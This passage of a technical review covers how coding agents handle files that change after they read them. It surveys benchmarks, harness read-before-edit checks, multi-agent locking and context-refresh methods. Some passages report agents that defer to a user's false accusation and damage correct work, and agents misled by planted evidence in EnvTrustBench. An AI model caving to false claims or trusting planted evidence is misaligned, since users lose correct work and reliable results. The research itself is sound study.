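Tan and colleagues also used 25 tasks each from two benchmarks with much larger repairs, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. A correct repair changes 361 lines on average in the first and 730 in the second. Agents had up to 500 steps. The harness inserted three different edits, after a quarter, half and three quarters of the number of commands the same model had used alone. Scores fell by an average of 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro but lost 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE. Several weaker models solved almost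 nothing on DeepSWE even without the edits, so their scores could barely fall, which makes the average fall smaller. With 25 tasks and two runs of each, a fall of 10 points is only five more failed runs.

### Why the runs failed

Tan and colleagues audited 526 runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without the edits. Two separate GPT-5.5 calls classified each failure, and a third settled the 6% of cases where they disagreed. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent replaced it with something else that was wrong. In 11.6%, it corrected only part of the affected code, and in 5.5%, it worked in the wrong place.

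Models failed in different ways. Both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the conflicting code in more than 70% of their failures. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in 17.2% of its failures and replaced it with another faulty version in 37.9%.

On the Django migration bug, GLM 5.1 corrected the save command and printed the whole file, which by then included the user's early stop. It left the early stop in place, ran some tests and failed the task. This was not a stale read, because the current text was in its context. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on a different Django bug after reading too little of the file. It mistook the user's messages for an attack hidden in the tool output, searched for the one line it meant to fix, and found it unchanged. It repaired that line correctly but left three copies of the code inserted just below it in the final file.

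Models that more often revised or removed the user's edit had smaller drops in tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 79.3% of its audited failures and MiniMax M2.5 in 15.4%. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between this rate and the change in tasks solved was 0.80. Nine models is a small sample, and the rates come only from failed runs. A stronger model may both challenge bad edits more often and repair the damage better, so the correlation doesn't show that training a model to challenge edits would improve its results.

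Models that read more after an edit did not consistently do better. In a sample of ten runs per model, Kimi K2.6 made more than three times as many reads after the final edit as GPT-5.5, but it acted against the edit in 80% of runs, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5. Across all 90 sampled runs, agents acted against the edit in 64 but still failed the task in 18 of those. Running more tests didn't clearly help either, since the median was one test in both the successful and the failed runs among those 64. On DeepSWE, GLM 5.1 made 31 more model calls per run with the edits than without them, but solved fewer tasks.

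Tan and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on where the agent looks, what correction it makes, and whether its tests exercise the affected behaviour. The number of reads per edit doesn't measure any of these.

### Separating an unseen change from an insistent user

SWE-Touch's main experiment is a poor test of whether an agent notices a changed file, because the simulated user tells the agent about the edit and the agent is already working on that code when the edit arrives. The agent then has to decide whether the user is right and, if not, repair the code, so a model that defers to users can fail even if it knows what the file contains.

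Deferring to a user can lead an agent to introduce errors even when no file has changed. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 365 tasks in which a user falsely accuses an agent of a mistake. Agents often damaged correct work in response, even though files in the workspace supported that work. Agents sometimes recognised this evidence but did not act on it.

Tan and colleagues separated the message from the edit by testing four models with each alone. The table gives the change in tasks solved, in percentage points, with up to three interventions per run:

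| Model | Message only | Silent edit | Message and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

The silent edit is closest to an ordinary stale read, because the code changes just after the agent has read or edited it and the agent gets no message. All four models did worse after a silent edit, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. The message alone changed results by −2.0 to +3.0 points. So for MiniMax M2.7, most of the harm came from the changed code rather than the user's insistence.

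The other three models' results are harder to interpret because each figure comes from a single run. In the main experiment, these four models' scores had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points between identical runs, so drops of 1.0 or 2.5 points could be chance. The small differences between silent and announced edits could be chance too.

An agent can fail even the silent-edit test in two ways. It may never look at the code again, or it may look, see the conflicting lines and take them for part of the original. The share of tasks solved is the same in both cases, but you could tell from a log which one happened. The second failure may well be common. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could come across a complete solution to their task in the working environment. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the agents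 found the solution in 79 to 81% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50% of cases. Some agents may have avoided it because it looked like cheating, but the gap shows that an agent can find information without acting on it.

Another control tested whether any outside edit would disrupt the agents. The harness inserted a small, correct step towards the repair that wasn't enough to solve the task. Across seven models, the average share of tasks solved fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the same models with conflicting edits, so the interruption itself did little harm. An agent that missed a helpful edit could still complete the repair as usual, so this result doesn't show that the agents noticed the edits. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because each run had at most one helpful edit but up to three conflicting ones.

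### Recovering from an outdated picture of a repository

Once an agent's picture of a project is out of date, it has to find out what changed and correct its work. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this kind of recovery. They call an agent out of sync at time *k* when its belief about the project, *Bₖ*, differs from the project's actual state, *Sₖ*:

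Bₖ ≠ Sₖ

This is broader than a stale read, because an agent's belief can also come from a summary or an earlier conclusion.

To create such cases, the researchers took a working Python project and replaced one function with an older version from the project's history, going back until the tests failed. In one case from Requests, a library for web requests, the old function accepts two arguments instead of the current four, which makes 131 tests fail. The researchers extracted 24,332 cases from 21 projects and evaluated agents on 300 of them. In half of those, the outdated code was a dependency that the tested module imported, which usually makes it harder to find.

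The agent had 30 turns to explore the project, propose repairs, or ask a simulated colleague who knew the full solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of seven models, solved 28.2% of the tasks alone and 33.7% when it could ask for help. GPT-4o solved 4.0% alone and 8.0% when it could ask. Working alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the file containing the outdated function in 64.1% of tasks, so it often found the right file without solving the task.

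Agents rarely asked for help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked most often, but did so in fewer than 5% of its turns. Successful agents asked more of their questions in the first half of a run. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini solved 86.3% of the tasks when given complete repair instructions, up from about 4% on its own. It evidently could make most of the repairs, although the instructions told it how to fix the code as well as what had changed.

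All seven models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. The results are also limited as evidence about stale reads, because every agent started with a failing test and so already had a sign that something was wrong. The outdated function was in the project itself, so rereading it would return the same code. To recover, the agent had to compare the function with the rest of the project.

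### Trusting an outdated note

An agent can also read a file at the right moment and still make a mistake because the file contains an outdated claim. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, a benchmark for this problem. Each case includes a misleading claim and another source the agent could check. In one case, an agent has to choose the ledger for a billing job. The job request and the official register point to the current ledger, but a guidance note recommends an archived one. A program checks the agent's final choice and then uses the log to determine whether the agent based it on the note.

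Sheng and colleagues ran 55 cases with 14 combinations of model and harness, five times each. Agents made the wrong choice in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest error rate, at 55.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, had the highest, at 96.4%. The EnvTrustBench project website, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, gives slightly different rates for most combinations but the same total.

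The best combination made no wrong choices in the cases about approving a database migration but chose wrongly in every run of the billing cases. In one migration case, the agent found a downloaded script containing a statement that the migration could go ahead. It read the script without running it, saw that running it would overwrite the decision file, and checked the official records first.

Sheng and colleagues describe these cases as stress tests and warn against reading the 83.3% as a real-world failure rate. They used results from earlier runs to write later cases, which may have made those cases harder. They also expected agents to do the tasks correctly without the misleading claim, so some of the wrong choices may be ordinary mistakes. Outdated information is only one of five kinds of misleading evidence in the benchmark; others include false command output and harmful scripts.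 If the guidance note itself is wrong, rereading it won't help, because the agent has to open the register.

Sheng and colleagues also inspected the source code of four harnesses: Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and OpenCode. All four could block a risky command or require approval for it, but none enforced a check that the information the command relied on was still current. Gemini CLI and OpenClaw partly supported such checks. They left out Claude Code because its source code is not public.

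## Refusing edits that rest on a missing or outdated read

A harness can refuse an edit if the agent has never read the file, or if the file has changed since the agent last read it, and tell the agent to read the file first. This works regardless of how confident the model is in its recall. The check covers only edits, and in most tools it looks only at the file the agent wants to change.

### Lost updates

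Programmers faced this problem long before agents existed. *SQL Access Patterns for Optimistic Concurrency Control* (2023) illustrates it with two processes withdrawing money from the same account. Process A reads the balance and calculates that its withdrawal will leave 900. Before A saves that figure, process B withdraws 200 and saves its own result, which A then overwrites with 900. The account should hold 700. Overwriting B's change this way is called a lost update.

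An agent can do the same to the online shop's settings. It reads the file, which has a free-shipping threshold of 100 and a shipping fee of 5. A user then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked to raise the fee to 6, the agent writes the whole file back from its context, which restores the old threshold of 100 without an error message. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a real lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

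Databases often prevent lost updates with locks, which would keep B away from the balance until A had finished. Locks are awkward for agents, because a model can take seconds or minutes between reading and writing, and everybody else would have to wait. The alternative is to let everyone read freely and compare just before writing. Many processors have an instruction for this, called compare-and-swap. It takes a location *x*, the value the program last saw there and the value it wants to write:

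if *x* = old, set *x* to new; otherwise change nothing and report failure

With this rule, A's attempt to write 900 fails because the balance has changed since A read it. A then rereads the balance, subtracts its withdrawal and writes 700.

The comparison and the write have to happen as one step, or another program can change the value in between. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an unofficial account, describes two checks, one before the user sees a permission dialog and another just before the write. Li reverse-engineered version 2.1.88 for *Why Claude Code Forces Itself to Read Files Before Editing Them* and found that it reads, changes and writes the file in one uninterrupted block of code. The block holds up only Claude Code's own tasks, so another process can still change the file in the very short gap that remains, contrary to Li's conclusion.

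### The check step by step

tidev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, has a read tracker that is short enough to follow in full:

1. When the agent reads a file, the tracker stores the time of the read, the file's modification time and its size in bytes.
2. When the agent tries to edit a file, the tracker looks for that record. If there is none, it refuses the edit and tells the agent to read the file first.
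3. If somebody has deleted the file since the read, the tracker refuses.
4. Otherwise it compares the file's current modification time and size with the stored ones. If either differs, it refuses, reports when the file last changed and when the agent last read it, and asks for a new read.
5. If both match, the edit can go ahead.

Lowering the shop's threshold from 100 to 50 makes the settings file one byte shorter and gives it a new modification time, so the size and time comparisons both fail. Raising the fee from 5 to 6 leaves the size unchanged, so only the time comparison detects the edit.

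### What to compare

The operating system already stores modification times, so comparing them takes almost no computation. But a file's modification time can change when its text doesn't, for instance when somebody saves it without changes, and the harness then refuses a valid edit. Another open-source tool, agent-code-lib, also relies on the modification time.

A content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's text, avoids these false refusals. If somebody changes the threshold to 50 and then restores it to 100, the hash is the same as before and the edit goes ahead. The harness has to read the whole file to calculate the hash, but this is quick for ordinary source files, and it can skip this step whenever the modification time hasn't changed.

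It is harder to decide how much of the file a read should cover. If any read counts for the whole file, an agent can edit lines it has never seen. If a read counts only for the lines it returned, the harness has to track them, and every insertion changes the line numbers below it. A check on the whole file also refuses an edit to one function if another has changed since the read.

If the harness only refuses the edit when the comparison fails, the agent has to make another model call to read the file. Returning the current text with the refusal avoids that call but may put a long file into the context. Some collaborative editors avoid refusals by merging everyone's small edits as they arrive. Merging prevents lost updates, but the agent's edit may still rest on a value that somebody has since replaced.

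### Zed and Claude Code

In November 2025, the code editor Zed added a modification-time check to its built-in agent. Feldman's *Fix stale edits* treats any difference between a file's stored and current modification times as a change, even though a system clock reset could also make them differ. The harness also refuses to edit a file with unsaved user changes, which don't affect the modification time on disk. After each successful edit, the harness stores the new time so that the agent's own edit doesn't block its next one.

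Three gaps remained in this version. Zed compared the times only if it had a record of an earlier read, so an agent could edit a file it had never opened. Reading only a range of lines created a record for the whole file. When a user reopened a saved conversation, Zed started with an empty record, so the agent could edit a file that had changed in the meantime. tidev stores its record in a database and can reload it with the session, so it can still catch that change.

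According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code was stricter before version 2.1.208 and refused every edit to a file that the agent hadn't read in the conversation or that had changed since it was read. The logs behind Laurenzo's complaint came from these earlier versions, so it's likely that many of the "unread edits" in them were to files the agent had read some time before.

The current rule depends more on the text the agent wants to replace. Claude Code's edit tool takes an old passage and a new one. The old passage must match the file exactly and appear only once, unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models still have to read a file before editing it. Newer models can edit an unread file if Claude Code could read it without asking the user for permission. Claude Code also no longer refuses an edit because the file has changed,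 as long as the old passage still matches unambiguously. The agent then gets a note that the file contains other changes, so it can reread the file before making edits that depend on them.

| | tidev | Zed, November 2025 | Claude Code, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never read the file | Refuses | Allows the edit | Refuses for older models; newer ones need a matching passage |
| File changed since the read | Refuses | Refuses | Allows the edit if the passage still matches |

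Anthropic describes editing a changed file this way as safe because Claude Code compares the passage with the current text. This prevents a lost update, since the tool replaces only that passage and leaves the user's other changes alone, but the new text can still be wrong. Suppose the shop's settings also contain a banner that reads "Free shipping available". After the user lowers the threshold to 50, the agent changes the banner to "Free shipping from 100". The old banner text matches exactly, so the edit goes through. The strict rule would have made the agent read the file first, and it would probably have seen the 50. Under the current rule, the agent has to act on the note after the edit.

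Claude Code also treats partial reads inconsistently. A read doesn't count if the read tool returns only the first page of a long file, but a shell command that prints a few chosen lines of a single file does, as does a search that returns only the matching lines.

### Agents that repeat the refused edit

A refusal is useful only if the agent then reads the file. According to a bug report, one command-line coding agent had 984 edits refused in seven days because the files had changed since it last read them. Practically all of these refusals came in 11 bursts, averaging 89.5 each. The longest burst had 295 refusals in a row within five minutes. In the report's example, the file had changed 21 seconds after the agent read it.

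The suspected cause is a formatter or similar program that changes the file between the read and the edit. The harness correctly refuses the edit, but the agent sends it again without re-reading the file. There were 295 refusals in five minutes, or about one a second. That is fast for a model writing each edit from scratch, so the harness may have repeated some edits itself, or the model may have sent several at once. The report doesn't give the total number of edits, so it can't show how common refusals were.

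It proposes three remedies: read the file again automatically before retrying, stop after about three attempts and ask the user, and wait briefly so that formatters can finish. Limiting the number of attempts is the simplest and would have cut the longest burst from 295 refusals to three. Waiting helps only when another program is still modifying the file.

Automatic rereading can do harm if the harness reads the file, updates its record and resubmits the old edit. The check would then pass even though the model had never received the new text, and an agent that rewrites whole files would cause the lost update the check is meant to prevent. The harness has to show the new text to the model and let it write a new edit.

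### Reads that have left the context

A tracker can keep its record of a read after the text has left the model's context. Suppose an agent reads the settings file, the harness compacts the conversation and nobody changes the file. The modification time still matches, so a tracker that keeps its record will allow the next edit even though the model now has only a summary. Clearing old tool results creates the same problem, because Anthropic clears them on its server and nothing obvious would cause a tracker in the client program to delete its record.

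None of the three tools has clear documentation on whether a read still counts after compaction. Anthropic's rule requires a read "in the current conversation" but doesn't specify whether that includes reads made before compaction. The tidev tracker has a function that erases a session's record, intended for cases such as deleting the session. The tracker itself doesn't call this function after compaction, though another part of the program could. Feldman's change to Zed doesn't deal with summaries either.

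Repeat reads could make the problem worse. Li found that when the agent asked for the same lines of a file again, Claude Code 2.1.88 returned only a short notice if the file hadn't changed. Li estimates that such requests make up roughly 18% of reads. The notice saves tokens while the earlier text is still in the context. But if compaction has removed that text and the harness still has its record of the earlier read, an agent that correctly rereads the file gets the notice without the text it needs.

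Users can test their tool by having an agent read a file, compacting the session, and asking for an edit without another read. If the edit goes through, the tool's record of the first read probably survived. In Claude Code, the test needs an older model such as Opus 4.6, because newer ones may edit unread files anyway. Users can then ask the agent to read the file again and see whether it gets the text or only a notice.

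An exact-match rule gives some protection, since a model that has lost the text will often get a long passage slightly wrong. It gives little protection for a short passage such as "fee = 5", which a summary may well preserve, and none when the agent overwrites the whole file. It is safest for the harness to erase the record of a read whenever it removes the text from the context, so that the agent has to open the file again.

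### What the check cannot catch

When an agent tells a customer that an order of 60 doesn't ship free, the harness never makes the comparison because the agent hasn't edited anything. The comparison also doesn't help when the agent writes a new help page with the old threshold, because a new file has no earlier version to compare. Agents that write from documents make most of their claims in replies or new files.

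A check can also miss an outdated read when the agent reads one file and edits another. The agent may read a threshold in the settings file, then write it into the checkout code after the settings have changed. If the checkout code hasn't changed, a check on that file alone will pass. *S-Bus* (2026) makes this point about ETags, the version labels that let a web server refuse an update to a page that has changed. An ETag covers only the page being updated, not the others the program read.

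Agents can also change files through the shell, for example with `sed` or a short script. These changes bypass a check built into the edit tool. A harness can detect them by comparing files before and after each command, but only once they have been made.

### Checks among several agents

Stale reads become more likely when several agents work on the same files. *CoAgent* (2026) lists the usual ways to avoid conflicts: run one agent at a time, give each agent its own files, or give each a copy of the project and merge the copies at the end. By the time the copies are merged, the agents may already have built on incompatible assumptions.

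Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, put all the agents in one shared folder and extended the check to everything an agent has read. Their system, STORM, gives each file a version number that goes up with every write. If *S* is the set of files an agent has read, each with the version *v* it saw, the agent may write only when

v_seen(g) = v_now(g) for every file g in S

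In the shop example, STORM would refuse the edit to the checkout code because the settings file has changed. The refusal includes the current text of the target file, what has changed in it since the agent last read it, and a list of the other files that are out of date. STORM also briefly reserves the target file for the refused agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's edits. Every agent has to leave a comment above each block it writes, saying what the block is for.

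Liu, Chen and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python projects in which agents have to fill in missing function bodies. In the table, the main figure is the average share of tests passed per project, and the figure in brackets is the share of all tests passed, which depends mostly on the largest projects.

| Model | One agent | Four agents, separate copies | Four agents, STORM |
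|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% (20.7%) | 63.8% (24.6%) | 82.5% (46.2%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% (34.0%) | 57.4% (16.7%) | 70.5% (61.4%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% (26.8%) | 44.0% (18.5%) | 63.2% (32.3%) |

STORM beat separate copies with all three models. The results against a single agent were mixed, since Qwen and DeepSeek had higher averages per project when they worked alone. The teams were also allowed more model calls than the single agent.

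The write check seems to explain only part of the gain. Without the comments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.5% to 70.9% per project and from 46.2% to 26.6% of all tests. When the agents were only instructed to keep to their own files, the scores were 65.4% and 24.0%, so the check without comments was only a few points better than an instruction. Knowing what the other agents intended apparently mattered more.

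STORM checks whole files, so two agents working on different functions in one file block each other, and a file that every agent uses becomes a bottleneck. It also can't refuse changes made through the shell and can only detect them afterwards.

Khan measured stale reads directly, in small teams of agents that share named pieces of text instead of files. He ran GPT-4o agents through three kinds of work, 100 sessions for each combination, and counted the sessions in which an agent acted on a value that another agent then replaced:

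| | Edit and review | Plan and carry out | Sort support tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check before writing | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The 100% and 0% in the top row follow from how Khan designed the tasks, so they don't measure how common stale reads are. In the remaining 3% of sessions, one agent read the first version of a ticket and passed on its decision without writing anything to the shared text. Only writes triggered the check, so it never ran, and the next agent received a decision based on an outdated ticket.

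The check also added little to token use. Khan found an increase of about 8% on one kind of work and none he could detect on the others. Locks, by contrast, raised token use for sorting tickets by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a further test of the check with heavy competition for the same text, each refusal led to roughly one repeated generation, so token use should rise by about 11% if one write in ten fails.

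Many refusals may be unnecessary, because an outdated value doesn't always change what the agent does. Khan gave agents the same context with either the old or the new value and compared their decisions. A reviewing agent decided differently in all 43 cases and an engineer in 18 of 33. An editor, which made little use of what it had read when writing its text, decided differently in none of 100. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines the same issue for agents that operate computing infrastructure. A harness could refuse stale edits from a reviewer and only warn an editor, but this would require knowing beforehand how much each agent relies on what it reads.

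How much this matters depends on whether agents share text they can all change. Khan searched 600 published logs of multi-agent systems and found no stale reads of this kind, mainly because few of those systems had such shared text. When he built a team of agents with a shared workspace, following a pattern from public documentation, stale reads appeared in 90 of 100 sessions.

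## Warning the model or replacing the outdated text

Refusing an edit protects the file but leaves the old observation in the context, where the agent can still base a reply or a new document on it. A harness that detects a change can also act on the context itself. If somebody lowers the shop's free-shipping threshold after the agent has read the settings, the harness has five options:

- Do nothing, so the model has only the old text.
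- Add a notice that the settings file has changed, and let the model decide whether to read it again.
- Show the difference, here that 100 has become 50, and keep the old text.
- Refresh the old text in place, so that the earlier observation now contains 50.
- Remove the old text and make the agent read the file again.

Claude Code adds a notice to warn the model, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*. Zed's agent used to keep attached files current by rebuilding their text. In *agent: Snapshot context in user message instead of recreating it*, Zubiaga and Scandurra replaced this with a fixed copy and a notice so that the provider could reuse more cached text. They planned to send the difference between the copy and the current file in a later version.

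### How Concord repairs an observation

Liu and colleagues built Concord to refresh or remove outdated text automatically. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records the name and version of the source, the range the agent read, and the position of the text in the context. It also indexes every observation by source, including observations held by other agents, so that when a file changes, it can use the file's name to find the text to repair.

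For local files, the version is a content hash. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) describes a tracker that didn't compare contents. When an agent read an unchanged file, the tracker advanced the version number and marked five tool outputs as outdated.

When a file does change, Concord compares the changed range with the range the agent read. If the agent read the first 20 lines and somebody edits line 200, the observation stays valid. If the ranges overlap, Concord finds the passage in the new version of the file, since earlier insertions may have moved it, and compares the old and new wording. It patches the old text in place if either of these conditions holds:

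- Both versions have the same number of tokens, *n*, and at most max(2, ⌊*n*/5⌋) of them differ.
- The two versions have a similarity score of at least 0.78, where 1 means identical.

Otherwise, or if it can't find the passage, Concord leaves the old text out of the next prompt and tells the agent to read the source again.

In a passage of 40 tokens, the first condition allows eight substitutions. Changing the threshold from 100 to 50 replaces about one token, so Concord would patch it. The rule measures only how much of the wording changed, and a one-word edit can reverse an answer. The patched text is correct, but Liu and colleagues describe a notice only for text that Concord removes. An agent that has already told a customer they must pay for shipping on an order of 60 may therefore get no sign that it should correct the message.

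### The comparison on 40 tasks

As described earlier, the agent in this test reads an altered fact, and the benchmark then restores the original. Each question required facts from several documents, which Liu and colleagues stored as files. For each question, they changed at least one sentence that the answer depended on, for example by replacing a date, a number or a name. The agent could search for text, find files, read a file and submit an answer. If it tried to answer while an altered sentence was still in place, the benchmark restored the file first.

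Liu and colleagues compared Concord with three alternatives. One did nothing. The alert condition added a line naming the changed file to the next tool output. The diff condition gave the agent a tool that showed the old and new wording, and blocked its answer until it had seen the latest differences. To set an upper limit, they also had the same agents answer the questions with files that never changed.

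| Model and condition | Correct, of 40 | Average steps per task | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | | | |
| Nothing | 20 | 4.40 | 589,720 |
| Alert | 26 | 4.33 | 609,750 |
| Diff | 36 | 7.10 | 1,079,420 |
| Concord | 40 | 4.03 | 502,596 |
| Files never changed | 40 | 3.03 | 285,417 |
| **GLM 5.2** | | | |
| Nothing | 15 | 4.68 | 408,511 |
| Alert | 23 | 4.65 | 430,712 |
| Diff | 31 | 6.73 | 663,430 |
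| Concord | 40 | 4.75 | 389,953 |
| Files never changed | 40 | 3.70 | 219,753 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | | | |
| Nothing | 24 | 5.60 | 562,851 |
| Alert | 31 | 5.83 | 621,379 |
| Diff | 38 | 8.20 | 903,032 |
| Concord | 40 | 5.38 | 524,862 |
| Files never changed | 40 | 4.58 | 410,820 |

The alert recovered six to eight more answers per model than doing nothing and used 3 to 10% more tokens. The diff recovered more answers than the alert, but agents needed about two to three extra steps per task. Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the diff, summed over the three models, and 5 to 15% fewer than doing nothing.

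Much of the diff's overhead probably comes from agents having to call a tool to get it. GLM 5.2 called the diff tool at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks, because restoring each file made the previous comparison out of date. It also read 2.25 files per task, compared with 1.30 under Concord. A harness could avoid some of these steps by appending the changed lines without waiting for a tool call, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

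All 40 of Concord's answers were correct, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. The two-task gap between Concord and the diff for DeepSeek V4 Pro could easily be chance, though the nine-task gap for GLM 5.2 is less likely to be. Each alteration replaced individual sentences, so most repairs were presumably small enough to patch. The results therefore provide little evidence about files that somebody has largely rewritten.

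The restricted tools also matter, because a coding agent could otherwise discover a change by running tests or a shell command. The Concord prototype detects only edits made through one tool, `apply_patch`, so it would miss the change in the shop example, which a person makes in an ordinary editor. Liu and colleagues suggest detecting such edits with file-system notifications or by checking sources at intervals, though interval checks can miss changes that follow each other quickly.

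### Whether the agent reads again after an alert

Liu and colleagues examined GLM 5.2's logs to find out why the alert worked only some of the time:

| What happened after the alert | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Agent read a file again | 17 of 18 |
| Alert appeared during the work, but the agent did not read again | 2 of 8 |
| Alert appeared only when the agent tried to answer, and it did not read again | 4 of 14 |

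Rereading probably helped, since it returned the restored sentence. But the agent chose when to reread, so the 18 tasks may have differed from the other 22 in other ways. An agent that is still undecided may be more likely both to reopen a file and to reach the right answer. In the 14 tasks with a late alert, the agent had already formed its answer. The numbers show a correlation within one model's runs. Measuring the effect would require forcing the agent to reread after the alert in a randomly chosen half of the tasks.

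In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested the effect of assigning a read to the agent. The agents inherited six one-line notes, each linked to a source record, and could inspect two records before making a business decision. One note said the company must not repeat a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn that rule. When six Claude and GPT models chose which records to inspect, their decisions fitted the current record in 34 of 150 runs. This rose to 145 of 150 when Nakayashiki assigned one of the two inspections to the outdated note.

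Where the record still agreed with the note, forcing the inspection changed the decisions by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to what the record contained. This is better evidence than Concord's logs that a new read improves answers, although it concerns inherited notes, and the experiment supplied the important record without the models asking for it. Nakayashiki also knew which record mattered, whereas a harness that tracks changes can detect which file somebody edited but not whether the edit affects the agent's task.

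He also tested a kind of notice by adding the date of the latest source record to every note. Three of the six sources had a newer record. With the dates, models inspected the important record 4.0 points less often, but the interval for the change ran from −11.3 to +3.3, so the result is inconclusive. Dates may help little when several sources have changed and the agent can check only a few. Without dates, models inspected the important record in 17.0% of runs when they could check two records and in 88.7% when they could check four.

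### Showing the current value

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) compared giving agents a reminder to check a value with giving them the new value. The agents worked through a browser in a simulated office. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment. The booking site showed a session's location, then changed it without announcing the change. Before the agent confirmed, the site showed either nothing extra, a reminder to verify the session and a link to its page, or the same reminder and link plus the new location.

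In the other task, the agent approved insurance claims. The correct amount was

approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

and the site lowered or raised the limit after the agent had read it. If a claim is 900, the deductible is 100 and the limit falls from 700 to 500, the agent should approve 500. The site showed either nothing extra or the current policy again.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
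|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The clinic result is the clearest evidence outside the Concord study that giving the agent the current value helps much more than prompting it to look the value up. The difference between the reminder and the new location remained significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all the tests in the paper. Sonnet 5's improvement was significant on its own but not after the correction. The reminder was also weaker than Concord's alert, because it contained an instruction to verify the location but no notice that the location had changed.

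Opus 5 needed no help with the insurance claims because it checked the policy again on its own. The instructions for that task referred to the policy in force at approval, which may have prompted the check. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still failed half the claims after receiving the current policy, so having the right value isn't always enough when the agent also has to calculate with it. Both tasks limited the number of actions, and displaying the value meant the agent didn't have to open another page, which may explain part of the gain.

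These agents received the new value without anyone editing their earlier observations. But their context held only the current page, a brief memo and a list of recent actions. In a long session, the old value may appear many more times.

### What it costs to change earlier text

Liu and colleagues counted every token equally, so their totals leave out the caching discount that a harness loses when it changes earlier text. This hardly affected the Concord test, where Claude Sonnet 5 used only about 12,600 tokens per task over four steps. In a session with 100,000 tokens of history, losing the discount can cost more than reading the file again.

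Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when deleting old text saves money. Suppose a harness deletes *B* tokens, *S* tokens follow them, the session has *R* requests left, and a cached token costs a fraction *c* of the normal price. Deleting pays when

*R* × *c* × *B* > (1 − *c*) × *S*

The left side is the saving from sending *B* fewer cached tokens with each remaining request. The right side is the extra cost of reprocessing the text that follows the deletion. In their example, a harness deletes 1,000 tokens that are followed by 5,000 more, and cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. The deletion saves 100 units per request but adds a one-time cost of 4,500, so it saves money only after 45 requests.

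Replacing outdated text with new text of the same length doesn't shorten the context, so it always costs more than doing nothing. It is more useful to compare replacement with adding the new version at the end and keeping the old one. Keeping both leaves *B* extra tokens in every later request, so the same rule determines when replacement is cheaper.

Take the earlier example of a 5,000-token file in a 100,000-token context, with 40 more model calls to come, GPT-6 Astra's prices and cached input at a tenth of the normal price. Suppose 80,000 tokens follow the file and the change is near its top. The extra costs compared with doing nothing are then:

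| Response | Extra cost | Versions in the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Append a notice of 50 tokens, with no new read | 0.25 cents | Old |
| Append the changed lines, 100 tokens | 0.5 cents | Old file and new lines |
| Append a notice, and the agent reads the file again | about 36 cents | Old and new |
| Refresh the file's text in place | about 77 cents | New |
| Remove the text, and the agent reads the file again | about 87 cents | New |

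If only 20,000 tokens followed the file, refreshing it in place would cost about 23 cents, less than a new read. A harness could therefore refresh recent observations and append corrections to older ones. Even when a refresh costs 41 cents more than a new read, the difference is small compared with an error that takes $20 of a developer's time to repair. The refresh would be worth it if it lowered the chance of that error by about two percentage points more than the new read did.

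Frequent changes are much more expensive. Yang and colleagues tested a method that keeps an agent's ten latest tool results and replaces older ones with placeholders, so the earlier text changes at almost every step. On 201 software tasks, this reduced cost by 19% and 25% for two Qwen models when cached tokens had no discount, but raised it by 116% and 87% when cached tokens were a tenth of the price. Changing the old text in batches, only when the rule above favoured it, reduced the increase to 2.8% and 1.8%.

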